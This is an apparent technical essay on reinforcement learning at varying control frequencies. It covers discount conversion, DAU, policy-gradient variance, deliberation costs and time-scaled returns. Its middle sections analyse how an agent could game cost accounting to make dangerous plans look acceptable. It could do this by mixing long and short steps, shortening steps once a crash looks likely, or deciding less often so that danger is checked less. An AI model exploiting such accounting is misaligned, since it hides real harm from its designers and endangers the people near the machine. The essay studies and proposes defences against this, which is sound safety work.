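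Their proof uses the same short-step approximation as the derivation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The gap between an action's value and V is roughly the advantage rate times the step length τ, so it shrinks in proportion to τ.

Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points per second by drifting towards the obstacle instead of steering away. The two actions then differ in value by 0.025 points at 20 decisions a second and by 0.0025 at 200. If the agent's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, it ranks the two actions wrongly about 4% of the time at the lower frequency and 43% at the higher, even though the discount is correct at both.

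The proof assumes that value changes smoothly with the state. This assumption can fail, for example at the last point from which the robot can still brake. There, one short action can lower the value by the full loss from a crash. The collapse therefore mainly hides gradual differences, such as a slow drift into danger.

Baird proposed learning the difference between Q and V separately and dividing it by the step, so that it approaches the advantage rate instead of vanishing as the step shrinks. Tallec and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in an algorithm called Deep Advantage Updating (DAU), in which one network estimates V and another estimates A. Without a further constraint, many different pairs of V and A would give the same Q. DAU prevents this by subtracting the advantage of the policy's own action from the second network's output, so that this action always has an advantage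 of zero.

Two other parts of the algorithm had to change with the step length. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the networks, has to shrink in proportion to τ. If it shrinks faster, the networks stop learning in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, their parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short physical time. Random exploration also has to persist from one decision to the next, because fresh random actions every half millisecond would cancel out almost completely.

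### What happened when researchers varied the step

Tallec and colleagues tested DAU against two standard algorithms that learn Q directly, DQN for a fixed set of actions and DDPG for continuous ones. The tasks included balancing a pole, swinging up a pendulum and controlling several simulated walking robots. Steps ranged from 0.01 to 0.0005 seconds for the pole and pendulum, and from 0.05 to 0.002 seconds for two of the walkers. The researchers averaged five runs per setting and compared the algorithms after equal amounts of physical time.

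They converted γ for the standard algorithms too, so a shrinking horizon can't explain the difference. DDPG still got worse at short steps on the four-legged "Ant" and on the running robot "Half-Cheetah", and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. DAU was fairly robust on the pendulum, on Ant and on a two-legged walker. It was not clearly robust on Half-Cheetah, where the robot can get stuck in poor behaviours such as walking on its head. The results for the pole were too noisy to interpret.

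DAU did not remove every dependence on step length either, because its agents learned from a memory of the last million transitions. At steps of 0.01 seconds, this memory holds almost three hours of experience, but at 0.0005 seconds it holds just over eight minutes. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed-size memory breaks the invariance they wanted.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of ranking actions by Q, have a different weakness. In the basic version, the agent tries slightly random actions, records the return and makes the actions that preceded a high return more likely. Each action gets credit for the whole return, including the part that was luck. Munos gave an example in 2006 in which the noise in this estimate grows without limit as the step shrinks. Park and colleagues proved a more general result. For an episode lasting T seconds, the total variance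 of the gradient estimate is at least

T c / (τ σ²)

σ² is the variance of the exploration noise (the smallest such variance, if the action has several components), and c is the least variance the return can have when the exploration noise is fixed. So c measures how much of the variation in the outcome the agent's choices can't account for.

With T = 10, c = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the bound is 800 at 20 decisions a second and 8,000 at 200. If the variance grows in line with the bound, the agent needs ten times as many episodes for an equally reliable gradient. Each episode also contains ten times as many decisions, so the agent has to process a hundred times as many decisions in total.

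The theorem requires c to be above zero, so it does not apply to a perfectly predictable simulator that always starts in the same state. It also covers only the basic estimate, whereas practical algorithms subtract a prediction of the return to reduce the noise. Park and colleagues think the variance would probably still explode if the learning rate and the amount of data per update stayed the same. Pathwise gradients can avoid the problem, but the version Munos proposed requires the agent to know how the reward changes with the state. Park and colleagues instead have the agent continue an action while the state stays within a region that the policy chooses.

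The most practical experiments on this question come from Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*. They began with a simulated arm that reaches for a target in episodes of 2.4 seconds. To keep the physics the same at every control frequency, they fixed the physics step at 2 milliseconds and varied only the interval between decisions, from 4 to 64 milliseconds. They trained the arm with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, using its usual settings and 30 independent runs per interval.

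PPO failed at 4 milliseconds per decision, with a return close to zero, and learned slowly at long intervals. Farrahi and Mahmood suspected that it failed because each update used too little data. A batch of about 2,000 decisions covers 32 seconds of movement at 16 milliseconds but only 8 seconds at 4 milliseconds, so they increased the batch size in inverse proportion to the interval. Together with changes to the discount, this improved on the usual settings at every interval they tried.

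Their finding about the discount is more awkward for the theory. They converted γ, along with a related setting that controls how far back PPO spreads credit for a reward, in the standard way. The conversion helped at long intervals but hurt at short ones for almost every batch size, perhaps because a longer horizon in decisions adds noise to the gradient. So they recommend converting only when the interval gets longer:

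γ′ = the smaller of γ and γ^(τ′/τ)

If γ is 0.99 with 16-millisecond steps, rescaling it for 64-millisecond steps gives 0.961 and keeps the horizon at 1.6 seconds. If γ instead stays at 0.99 when the step shortens from 16 to 4 milliseconds, the horizon shrinks to 0.4 seconds, and the weight of an event one second ahead falls from 0.53 to 0.08.

This recommendation is reasonable if γ is only a setting that helps the agent learn. Farrahi and Mahmood treat it this way, judging every policy by its undiscounted return and using the discounted return as a stand-in. But a designer who relies on the discounted return to penalize late harm would give up most of that penalty in exchange for easier learning. The loss matters little on a short reaching task, but the result doesn't show that the same tradeoff would be safe for a robot that can run into something two seconds later.

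Soft actor-critic, the algorithm underlying SEAC, was less fragile on the same arm. At 4 and 8 milliseconds, its performance dropped sharply when the agent began to use what it had learned, but soon recovered. At 64 milliseconds, it learned more slowly and never quite matched its performance at the other step lengths. Farrahi and Mahmood also tested their adjusted settings on a second simulated task and on a real robot arm. The agent always learned with these settings and performed at least as well as with the usual ones, although each new task still needs some initial tuning.

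Han and Ji (2025), in *Continuous Soft Actor-Critic*, rebuilt soft actor-critic from the continuous-time theory. Their algorithm learns value from martingale conditions like those of Jia and Zhou, and they derive rules for adjusting its settings as the step shrinks. They also extend it to cooperating or competing agents. They report that it performed robustly in simulated multi-agent tasks with different step lengths, and better than other mainstream methods. This suggests that an actor-critic method can cope with short steps if its designer adapts more than the discount, but the claim concerns task performance, not safety.

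### The price of coarse steps

Using long steps to avoid the problems of short ones makes the agent slower to react and can also make the estimate of value less accurate. Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) studied the second effect in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, asking how finely an agent should sample a continuous process if it can collect only a limited amount of data.

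When the total number of samples is fixed, sampling more often approximates the reward between samples better but covers fewer episodes, so the estimate has more random error. With 10,000 samples and ten-second episodes, sampling every 0.005 seconds covers five episodes, while sampling every half second covers 500. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is ten times smaller with 500 episodes. But when samples are half a second apart, a near miss that lasts a fifth of a second can fall entirely between two of them.

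Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues proved that an intermediate step length is best for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and that the best length depends on the data budget. Their simulations showed the same trade-off in standard nonlinear control tasks. The argument depends on samples being scarce, as they are in a simulator, where each one takes computation. On a real robot, operating time is often scarce instead, and sampling faster during a ten-second episode doesn't reduce the number of episodes the robot can run.

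*Investigating Two Policy Gradient Methods Under Different Time Discretizations* (Farrahi, 2021) cites a 2018 experiment by Mahmood and colleagues in which a real robot arm also performed better with an intermediate interval than with either the shortest or the longest. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński's algorithm shortens its actions during training instead of using a single compromise length. They report better results than the leading algorithms of the time on four simulated walking and running robots.

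### Return is not a measure of safety

None of these studies measured safety cost. Tallec and colleagues, Farrahi and Mahmood, and Park and colleagues compared returns. Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues studied the error in estimated value. Holme and colleagues came closest, because they counted failed transitions and required the waves to remain stable for 20 time units, but they did not track a separate cost for what happened to the engine during a transition.

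An undiscounted return would count a late crash in full if the reward includes crashes. But it adds the crash to everything else the agent earned, so a faster or smoother policy can offset a few more collisions. A direct test would raise the control frequency on a task with delayed harm, once with γ unchanged and once with γ converted, and count the collisions. The arithmetic implies that an agent with an unconverted γ will accept more late crashes. The learning problems at short steps could add collisions in both conditions, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

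## When can an agent lower its apparent cost by changing its step length?

Suppose the robot drives along the edge of a loading dock for ten seconds. It follows the same path at the same speed whether it decides every 0.05 seconds or every 0.4 seconds, so the danger is the same, but it makes 200 decisions in the first case and 25 in the second. Any difference in cost between the two runs comes from how the designer chose to calculate it. The *apparent cost* is the amount by which the harm lowers the agent's return after the software has counted and discounted it.

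A lower apparent cost can make a dangerous plan look worthwhile, as it did for the robot that cut a corner. In that case, the designer's change to the control frequency lowered the apparent cost. An agent that chooses its own durations can itself lower the apparent cost, for example by taking much shorter steps under a per-decision discount once a crash is unavoidable.

### The calculation

The comparison uses a per-decision discount of γ = 0.99 and a time-scaled discount of exp(−ρτ), with ρ = 0.2 per second. The two are almost equal at a step length of 0.05 seconds, where the time-scaled discount is 0.990. At 0.4 seconds, the time-scaled discount is 0.923. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches the same conversion by counting base steps, since an agent that holds each action for k base steps faces a decision problem with discount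 γᵏ. Eight base steps of 0.05 seconds give 0.99⁸, also about 0.923.

The software can count a running cost, such as the danger of driving beside the edge, in two ways. It can add 1 point at the start of every decision step, or it can integrate a cost rate of 1 point per second over physical time. Combining these two methods with the two discounts gives four cases.

With a per-decision discount and a charge per decision, the apparent cost is

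1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

where N is the number of decisions. For N = 200 this is 86.6, and for N = 25 it is 22.2.

If the software instead integrates the cost over each step, each charge is multiplied by the step's length. Multiplying the same sums by 0.05 and 0.4 gives 4.3 and 8.9. (This leaves out discounting within a step, which a per-decision discount doesn't define.) The order is now reversed, with the long steps having about twice the apparent cost of the short ones.

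A time-scaled discount with a charge per decision replaces γ with exp(−ρτ) in the sum, which becomes

(1 − exp(−10ρ)) / (1 − exp(−ρτ))

The numerator depends only on the ten seconds and equals 0.865. The denominator is 0.00995 for short steps and 0.0769 for long ones, so the apparent costs are 86.9 and 11.2.

The last combination, a time-scaled discount with integrated cost, satisfies both conditions of the step-invariance proof, so the apparent cost is (1 − exp(−10ρ))/ρ, or 4.3, at any step length.

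The per-decision discount gives a harm of 100 at a fixed date, ten seconds away, a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰ if the agent makes 200 decisions in that time and 0.99²⁵ if it makes 25. The time-scaled discount gives it a weight of exp(−2) in both cases. A harm of 100 that falls at the next decision is always one decision away, so the per-decision discount multiplies it by 0.99 at any step length. The time-scaled discount gives it less weight the longer the agent waits before that decision.

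| Harm and how the software counts it | Discount | Apparent cost, 0.05 s steps | Apparent cost, 0.4 s steps | Steps that look cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost, 1 per decision | per decision | 86.6 | 22.2 | long |
| Running cost, 1 per second, integrated | per decision | 4.3 | 8.9 | short |
| Running cost, 1 per decision | time-scaled | 86.9 | 11.2 | long |
| Running cost, 1 per second, integrated | time-scaled | 4.3 | 4.3 | neither |
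| Harm of 100 at ten seconds | per decision | 13.4 | 77.8 | short |
| Harm of 100 at ten seconds | time-scaled | 13.5 | 13.5 | neither |
| Harm of 100 at the next decision | per decision | 99.0 | 99.0 | neither |
| Harm of 100 at the next decision | time-scaled | 99.0 | 92.3 | long |

In three of the eight rows, an agent can lower its apparent cost by taking longer steps, as is commonly claimed. In two others, shorter steps lower it instead. Both of those rows combine a per-decision discount with a harm that the software places correctly in physical time. The clearest counterexample is the dated harm, where the apparent damage is more than 80% lower with short steps than with long ones.

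Shortening has no natural limit either. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the integrated cost of the drive along the dock falls to 1.0, although the robot accumulates 10 points of undiscounted cost whatever it does. The apparent cost of the harm at ten seconds falls to 0.004.

### Fewer charges or smaller weights

The drop in apparent cost from 86.6 to 22.2 comes entirely from undercounting, and the discount makes the drop smaller. Without any discounting, the software would charge 200 points for the short steps and 25 for the long ones, an eightfold drop. With the per-decision discount, the drop is only about fourfold, because the average charge has a weight of 0.43 with short steps and 0.89 with long ones.

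The time-scaled discount removes this partial protection. The average weight on a charge is then 0.43 for short steps and 0.45 for long ones, so the apparent cost falls almost in proportion to the number of charges. If the software charges at the end of each step instead of the start, the apparent cost is 86.0 with short steps and 10.4 with long ones, and the discount slightly increases the gain from lengthening steps. Either way, correcting the discount without changing how charges are counted strengthens the agent's incentive to lengthen its steps.

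The ten-second limit also matters. If the robot never left the edge, a charge of 1 per decision with γ = 0.99 would add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, at both step lengths. Longer steps would not lower the total, because the agent would incur charges less often but discount later ones less. In the first row, long steps lower the total only because the danger ends and fewer charges fit into the time before that. In the other combinations, longer steps still change the total in the same direction when the danger is endless. Integrated cost with a per-decision discount gives 5 for short steps and 40 for long ones, and a charge per decision with a time-scaled discount gives 100.5 for short steps and 13.0 for long ones.

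If the software doesn't discount within the step, the fourth row becomes 4.35 and 4.50, so long steps look slightly worse. FiGAR avoids this error because, as Park and colleagues describe it, its reward for a decision is the discounted sum of the rewards over the holding time.

### Changing the step length along the way

The table assumes one step length for the whole run. Under a per-decision discount, an agent that chooses each duration separately can do better by making few decisions before its rewards and many before its harms.

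Suppose a plan earns 5 points after four seconds and causes a harm of 100 at ten seconds. At ρ = 0.2, its correct value is 2.2 − 13.5 = −11.3. With γ = 0.99 per step, constant steps of 0.05 seconds give almost the same value, and constant steps of 0.4 seconds give −73.3. But if the agent takes ten steps of 0.4 seconds to collect the reward and then 600 steps of 0.01 seconds, the reward has a weight of 0.90 and the harm a weight of only 0.002. The plan then appears to be worth +4.3, so combining long and short steps makes a plan the agent should reject look acceptable.

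Changing the step length can lower an agent's apparent cost because it changes the weight of everything that comes later. A hundred steps of 0.01 seconds take one second and reduce the weight of all later consequences by 63%. This reduction benefits an agent that expects mainly harm, while an agent that expects mainly reward does better with long steps. The incentive can therefore switch between short and long steps several times in one run, and the average step length over the run may not show this.

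### Recorded late or really postponed

The last row of the table covers two different situations with the same arithmetic. In the first, the robot carries a loose crate that will fall when it next changes its command. If it decides again after 0.05 seconds, the crate falls then, and the apparent cost is 99.0. If it holds its course for ten seconds, the crate falls ten seconds from now, and the time-scaled cost is 13.5. The cost is lower because the robot has actually postponed the fall, and by choosing ρ = 0.2 the designer chose to count a harm ten seconds away about a seventh as much as one now. Someone who finds this result absurd disagrees with the discount rate, and more accurate accounting won't resolve that disagreement.

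In the second situation, the crate falls after 0.05 seconds however long the agent holds its course, but the software checks for fallen crates only when the agent makes a decision. Holding the course for ten seconds again reduces the apparent cost from 99.0 to 13.5. This time it delays only the detection of the fall, so the correct cost is still 99.0.

A designer can distinguish a real change in harm from an accounting error by recording the physical time of every harmful event, independently of the agent's decisions, and discounting each event by exp(−ρt). If the result matches the cost in the agent's return, any reduction reflects a change in what happened; otherwise, the return contains an accounting error. By this test, the differences between short and long steps in the first three rows and the fifth are all errors, provided the designer intends ρ = 0.2. The difference in the last row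 is an error only if the harm was not actually delayed.

The per-decision discount also fails the test in the seventh row, but in a way that a safety engineer might welcome. It assigns the crate a cost of 99.0 even if the robot holds its course for ten seconds, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. Replacing it with a time-scaled discount corrects the treatment of dated harms but creates a new incentive to postpone.

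### The sign of a terminal reward

The clearest published statement of such an incentive concerns a reward, not a cost. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle through re-entry. At each decision the agent chose the shape of the next stretch of trajectory and its duration, between 2 and 30 seconds. The researchers considered a reward that is positive, certain to arrive, and paid only at the end. If the run takes H decisions and the final reward is r, the return is

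R = γᴴ⁻¹ r

If two runs earn the same final reward, the one with fewer decisions has the higher return, so the agent tends to choose longer actions. Williams and colleagues welcome this effect because they expect longer actions to improve exploration and eventually the policy.

The argument is correct and agrees with the fifth row of the table once the sign changes. A reward of 100 at ten seconds is worth 77.8 with long steps and 13.4 with short ones. (Their exponent is H − 1 because they assign the final reward to the last step, whereas the table counts the harm after that step. The difference is a single factor of γ.)

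For a penalty, put r = −D, with D positive, and compare two runs with H₁ decisions and H₂ decisions, where H₁ is smaller. Because γ lies between 0 and 1,

γ^(H₁−1) > γ^(H₂−1)

Multiplying both sides by −D reverses the inequality:

−D γ^(H₁−1) < −D γ^(H₂−1)

The run with more decisions now has the higher return. The same discount that leads the agent to take longer actions before a reward therefore leads it to take shorter ones before a penalty.

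Both versions require the final outcome to be the same in the two runs. They also do not specify how the agent changes H. It can make fewer decisions by finishing sooner, without lengthening any action, or make more decisions by avoiding harm for longer. In the second case, the agent actually postpones the harm, so the higher return is partly justified.

Most real tasks can end in success or failure. Suppose success is worth 10 points, a crash loses 100, and the agent doesn't yet know which will happen. The expected final reward is zero when the probability of a crash is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that probability the expected reward is positive, so with a per-decision discount the agent scores better by taking longer steps. Above it the expected reward is negative, and the agent scores better by taking shorter ones. Since an agent usually learns more about its prospects during a run, it may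 begin with long steps and switch to very short ones once a crash looks likely. An observer could easily mistake this for sensible caution, because a careful agent would also react more often near danger.

The reward in the shuttle experiments avoids this problem. In a second task, the agent had to reach a target through a field of floating debris, and hitting an obstacle ended the run with no further reward. A crash was therefore worth zero, and zero discounted over any number of decisions is still zero, so shorter steps can't make a crash look better. However, this reward treats a crash the same as any other failure to reach the target, which is usually wrong for a machine that can injure people.

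The same experiments provide little evidence of how strong the incentive is. Williams and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 throughout. On a 2,000-second flight, for example, the final reward would have a weight of 0.905 with two-second decisions and 0.993 with thirty-second decisions. Lengthening every decision in the flight would therefore raise the weight by about 10%, and lengthening any single action would raise it very little.

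They compared an agent that chose its own durations with one that had to hold every action for four seconds. Over 1,000 varied starting conditions, the agent that chose its durations never missed the target zone, while the fixed-duration agent missed it 955 times. But the fixed-duration agent also received a bonus for random exploration that the other did not, and it couldn't take long actions. The result fits their view that long actions help an agent learn, but it doesn't show that the discount caused the agent to choose them. The agent that chose its durations held its actions for longer over most of the flight and made finer adjustments near the end, but any well-trained agent might do that.

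### Charges that designers add on purpose

The first and third rows of the table describe a charge per decision as an accounting error. Several research groups have added the same charge deliberately to make the agent decide less often, and their results show how strongly agents respond to it.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, worked with *options*, which are small policies that the agent runs until a learned stopping rule ends them. Without a charge, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100% in their Atari games, so every option lasted a single step. They then subtracted a *deliberation cost* η each time the agent switched. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), and the average charge per step is

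(1 − γκ) η

For an option that stops after one step, κ is zero and the charge is η per step. For an option that lasts eight steps on average, κ is 0.875, and with γ = 0.99 the charge falls to 0.13η per step. The third row of the table has nearly the same ratio, since a 0.4-second step is eight times as long as a 0.05-second one.

Harb and colleagues tried values of η from 0 to 0.03, and the stopping probability fell quickly as η rose. The size of the effect differed between games, because the deliberation cost matters only in proportion to a game's other rewards. In the maze game Amidar, options with a deliberation cost ended mostly at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make. Scores often improved, for example from 512 to 880 in Amidar at one setting, but they varied considerably between values of η. Long options are less risky than holding one action for a long time, because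 the policy inside an option keeps reacting to what happens.

A robot experiment in *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a held command. The agent chooses an action and how many base steps to hold it for. Its reward for each decision is the discounted sum of task rewards over those steps minus a fixed charge c, and the discount from one decision to the next is γ raised to the number of steps. The task reward therefore follows the fourth row of the table, where duration doesn't matter, and the charge follows the third, where a longer duration lowers the apparent cost.

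On a simulated four-legged robot that could decide up to 50 times a second, a penalty of 0.001 or less per decision had no effect on the control frequency. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the frequency dropped sharply while the task reward held up. At 0.05 and above, the task reward collapsed. This is plausible because at c = 0.05, an agent deciding 50 times a second would lose 50 points over a 1,000-step episode, in which the robot earns about 30.

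Sukhija and colleagues also built a version that adjusts the charge automatically to meet a limit on the number of decisions. On average, it stayed within about 5% of the limit. When the limit was 30% or 40% of the maximum rate, the agent met it but performed the task worse than an ordinary fixed-rate controller. A danger penalty recorded by the software once per decision has the same mathematical form as c. If it is large enough, the agent can be expected to respond the same way, giving up real performance to be checked less often.

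But an agent that takes long steps may not be avoiding a charge. When a small radio-controlled car had to drift into a parking space, its control frequency hardly changed with the charge c. It made between 4 and 10 decisions a second, depending on the longest hold it could choose. Sukhija and colleagues conclude that the task can be solved at a low frequency, and that the policy learns this from the dynamics alone.

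*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) extends the deliberation cost by learning a different charge for each state and option, so the incentive to continue an option also varies. *MOSEAC* (2024), a successor to SEAC, combines a fixed penalty per decision with a scaling of the task reward that depends on the action's duration. If that scaling also applies to a crash penalty, the recorded size of a crash depends on how long the agent held its last action, which gives the agent another way to lower its apparent cost. *Learning When to Act* (2026) has a safety layer that checks the chosen interval itself, which limits how far the agent can lengthen its steps, regardless of the reward.

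A deliberate charge can also offset the incentive to shorten steps. Suppose a crash of size D lies N decisions ahead and ends the run, and each decision until then costs c. With a per-decision discount, the apparent cost is

c (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) + D γᴺ

The apparent cost depends on the number of steps, N, unless the charge per step, c, equals (1 − γ)D. With a smaller charge, the agent gains from short steps, and with a larger one, it gains from long steps. SEAC subtracts 1 point per decision and 100 for a crash, and appears to apply γ = 0.99 once per decision. If so, its charge is at the break-even point, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, and an agent one second from an unavoidable crash would have almost nothing to gain from taking many short steps. This is probably a coincidence, because Wang and Beltrame introduced the charge to represent computing energy. Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 without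 changing anything else would move the charge away from the break-even point.

### An agent that learns its own discount

Changing the step length is an indirect way to influence the discount. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built an agent with a more direct one. It lives in a simulated ring-shaped world where it gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it. It also loses 2 points per unit of time inside a zone of danger that sweeps past periodically. One of its modules produces a "felt duration", d, from inputs that include the elapsed time, the change in the agent's internal state, surprise and the presence of danger. This number alters the discount:

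γ_eff = γ^(1 + 0.1(d − 1))

with γ = 0.99, and with limits that keep the result between 0.9 and 0.999. When a lot is happening, d rises and the agent gives less weight to the future.

In theory, this could hide a great deal of harm. If γ_eff fell to its lower limit of 0.9, a predator attack 20 decisions away would have a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.82, but d would have to be about 96 to reach that limit. The upper limit of 0.999 never applies, because Xie's module never outputs a felt duration below 0.1 and so γ_eff can't rise above 0.991.

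In practice the discount barely changed. In one training run that Xie examined in detail, felt durations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, which gave discounts between 0.99009 and 0.99027. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, these correspond to horizons of about 101 to 103 decisions. The agent did no better with its self-monitoring modules than without them. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, it ate 0.75 items of food per death with them and 0.74 without, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

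It isn't clear that training would have pushed the discount towards hiding harm. The module has no objective of its own and learns only through the effect of γ_eff on the policy update, which uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. The standard form of this algorithm minimises −log π × (G − b), where π is the probability of the chosen action, G the return and b a baseline. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so lowering G also lowers this quantity. If Xie's program lets the gradient flow through G in this form, it trains the module to lower the calculated return, which means giving a future penalty more weight. An algorithm that adjusts the discount to increase the return directly would give the penalty less weight, so the direction of the change depends on how the discount is trained.

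Xie's agent also doesn't choose its step lengths. The environment draws them at random, between 0.5 and 2 time units. The formula gives a long step nearly the same discount as a short one, but the cost of being in the danger zone depends on elapsed time. This case is in the second row of the table, where short steps would lower the apparent cost if the agent could choose them.

### Calculation and experiment

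None of these experiments isolates the effect of the discount on an agent's choice of step length. Sukhija and colleagues come closest to showing an agent that lengthens its steps to lower a recorded cost, but they varied the charge and kept the discount time-scaled throughout. Their results support the third row of the table. The rows with a per-decision discount are supported only by arithmetic and the assumption that a trained agent will find the step length that scores best in that arithmetic.

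*Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) compares the two discounts directly. Its agent assigns elevators to passengers and makes a decision each time a new passenger arrives. The per-decision discount led to better average rewards and shorter waiting times than the time-scaled one. At night, hours can pass between arrivals, so a single step can contain tens of thousands of the time units used to scale the discount. The time-scaled discount then shrinks the value of the next state to almost nothing, which makes learning unstable. Very little also happens during these long gaps, so the reward for a step is hardly related to its length.

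This is a point in favour of the simpler discount, but it is irrelevant to the exploit. Passengers determine the length of each step, so the agent can't change it to improve its score.

A preference for short actions can also arise without discounting. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains agents to do machine-learning work, in which some actions take much longer to run than others. When many copies of the agent run in parallel, those that pick fast actions finish more often and so contribute more updates. Standard training therefore settled quickly on actions that were fast but not the best. To correct this, the paper weights each update by the action's duration divided by the average duration in the batch.

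An experiment on the exploit would have to rule out this bias, and also the opposite tendency of long actions to make exploration easier. A researcher could do this by training the same agent on two tasks with the same physics, one ending in a reward and the other in an unavoidable penalty of the same size at the same second. With a per-decision discount, the agent should take longer steps in the first task and shorter ones in the second, because the terminal-reward argument reverses for a penalty. With a time-scaled discount, that difference should disappear. Easier exploration would favour long steps in both tasks, and extra updates from fast actions would favour short steps in both, so neither could produce the reversal.

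## Does scaling the discount with elapsed time solve the problem?

A time-scaled discount gives a crash at a given second the same weight however the agent divides up the time before it, so taking many short steps no longer reduces that weight. But several of the algorithms that use such a discount also add or subtract a term at each decision, which still biases the agent towards shorter or longer steps. Implementers can also easily scale the discount in one part of an algorithm and forget to do so in another.

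### The procedure

At every physics step, or every sensor reading on a real robot, the software adds up reward and cost, discounted back to the moment of the last decision. When the decision step ends, the software discounts the value of the next state by the time that actually passed. In pseudocode:

```
observe x
repeat until the run ends:
    u, τ_chosen ← policy(x)
    R ← 0,  τ ← 0
    while τ < τ_chosen and the run has not ended:
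        apply u for one physics step of length dt
        r ← reward rate during that physics step (costs negative)
        R ← R + exp(−ρτ) · r · dt
        for each harm of size D, s seconds after the decision:
            R ← R − exp(−ρs) · D
        τ ← τ + dt
    observe x′
    V′ ← 0 if the run has ended, otherwise V(x′)
    δ ← R + exp(−ρτ) · V′ − V(x)
    store (x, u, τ, R, x′, δ)
    x ← x′
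```

Here δ is the temporal-difference error. The code treats the weight as constant within a physics step. With physics steps of 0.005 seconds and ρ = 0.2, this causes an error of about 0.05%.

The measured duration τ can differ from the one the agent chose. A run can end halfway through a step, and on a real robot a late message can stretch a step of 0.05 seconds to one second. If the software discounted by the chosen duration, it would give everything after the delay a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.82.

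Many algorithms add up the rewards from several decisions before they rely on the learned value. The weights then depend on the total time so far. For two decisions, the return is

G = R₁ + exp(−ρτ₁) R₂ + exp(−ρ(τ₁ + τ₂)) V(x₃)

where x₃ is the state after the second step.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also need an estimate of each decision's advantage. The usual one adds up the temporal-difference errors of later steps, with weights that shrink by an additional factor λ. A small λ makes the estimate rely mostly on the critic, and a large one makes it rely on the rewards that actually followed. The software works backwards from the end of the run:

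Aₖ = δₖ + exp(−ρτₖ) λ^τₖ Aₖ₊₁

with λ defined per second. Zhao and colleagues use this form to train their network for choosing execution horizons, but count base steps instead of seconds. Sukhija and colleagues describe scaling the discount in the same recursion, but don't mention scaling λ.

If λ is applied once per decision, the number of decisions affects learning again. Suppose a 100-point crash comes two seconds after a decision, and the critic hasn't yet learned to predict it. With λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, the crash lowers the decision's estimated advantage by about 9 points if the agent takes 40 short steps in those two seconds, and by about 52 points if it takes five long ones. The difference disappears once the critic is accurate. Until then, an agent that takes short steps learns more slowly which decision led to the crash.

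### When the agent sees only the end of a step

The procedure assumes that the software can measure reward during a decision step. Many robot set-ups give only one reward per decision, computed from the state at the end of the step, and slow sensors can make more frequent measurement impossible. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual return then discounts each reward as if it arrived at the start of its step, although the agent measures it at the end. The first reward, for example, gets a weight of 1, as if it arrived at the moment of the decision.

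Let rₖ be the reward rate that the agent measures at the end of step k. The usual return, with the discount already scaled by time, is

r₁τ₁ + exp(−ρτ₁) r₂τ₂ + exp(−ρ(τ₁ + τ₂)) r₃τ₃ + …

De Asis and Sutton start the discounting one step earlier:

exp(−ρτ₁) r₁τ₁ + exp(−ρ(τ₁ + τ₂)) r₂τ₂ + …

Both sums approach the continuous-time return as the steps shrink. For longer steps, the corrected sum is expected to be closer, because the discount curve is steep at first and then flattens. A rectangle with the curve's height at the start of a step therefore overshoots by more than one with its height at the end undershoots.

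If all steps have the same length, the correction multiplies the whole return by one constant, so it doesn't change which action looks best. If step lengths vary, each step gets a different factor. De Asis and Sutton tested this case on a simulated servo motor that had to reach a target. The average interval between decisions was 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with random variation and a 1% chance of a delay of about a second. They trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, over 100 runs. After they accounted for the correction slightly shrinking each update, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one, and it did better as the intervals grew.

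Their discount was steep, with a factor of 0.25 per second, so the correction applied a discount factor of 0.85 over a 120-millisecond step. At ρ = 0.2 that factor would be 0.98, and the benefit would probably be much smaller.

The correction also changes which step lengths appear to reduce a running cost. A constant cost of 1 point per second has a true value of 5 points at ρ = 0.2. With 0.4-second steps, the usual return gives 5.20 and the corrected return gives 4.80, errors of about 4% in opposite directions. With five-second steps, they give 7.91 and 2.91. The corrected return is still more accurate, but an agent that chooses its step lengths could use five-second steps to bring its apparent cost 42% below the true value. Under the usual return, longer steps make the cost look larger.

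For a running cost, it is better to multiply the measured rate by Bradtke and Duff's factor, (1 − exp(−ρτ))/ρ, than by τ. This factor is the integral of the discount over the step, and it gives the exact discounted cost if the rate is constant. De Asis and Sutton suggest using this integral in future work.

No such formula can recover when a single harmful event happened. De Asis and Sutton welcome that their correction gives less weight to whatever follows a very long delay. In their experiment, a crash recorded after a one-second delay would get a quarter of its full weight. That is correct if the crash happened at the end of the second, but far too low if it happened at the start.

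### Learning a movement and its duration together

In *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options*, Karimi, Jin and colleagues (2022) built the full procedure into an algorithm called continuous-time continuous options (CTCO). At each decision, the agent chooses a short, smooth movement and how long it should last, up to a maximum. The program builds the movement as a curve of motor commands from a few overlapping bumps. With a single bump, the command stays constant, as in the systems that repeat an action. The robot carries out the whole movement before the agent observes the state again.

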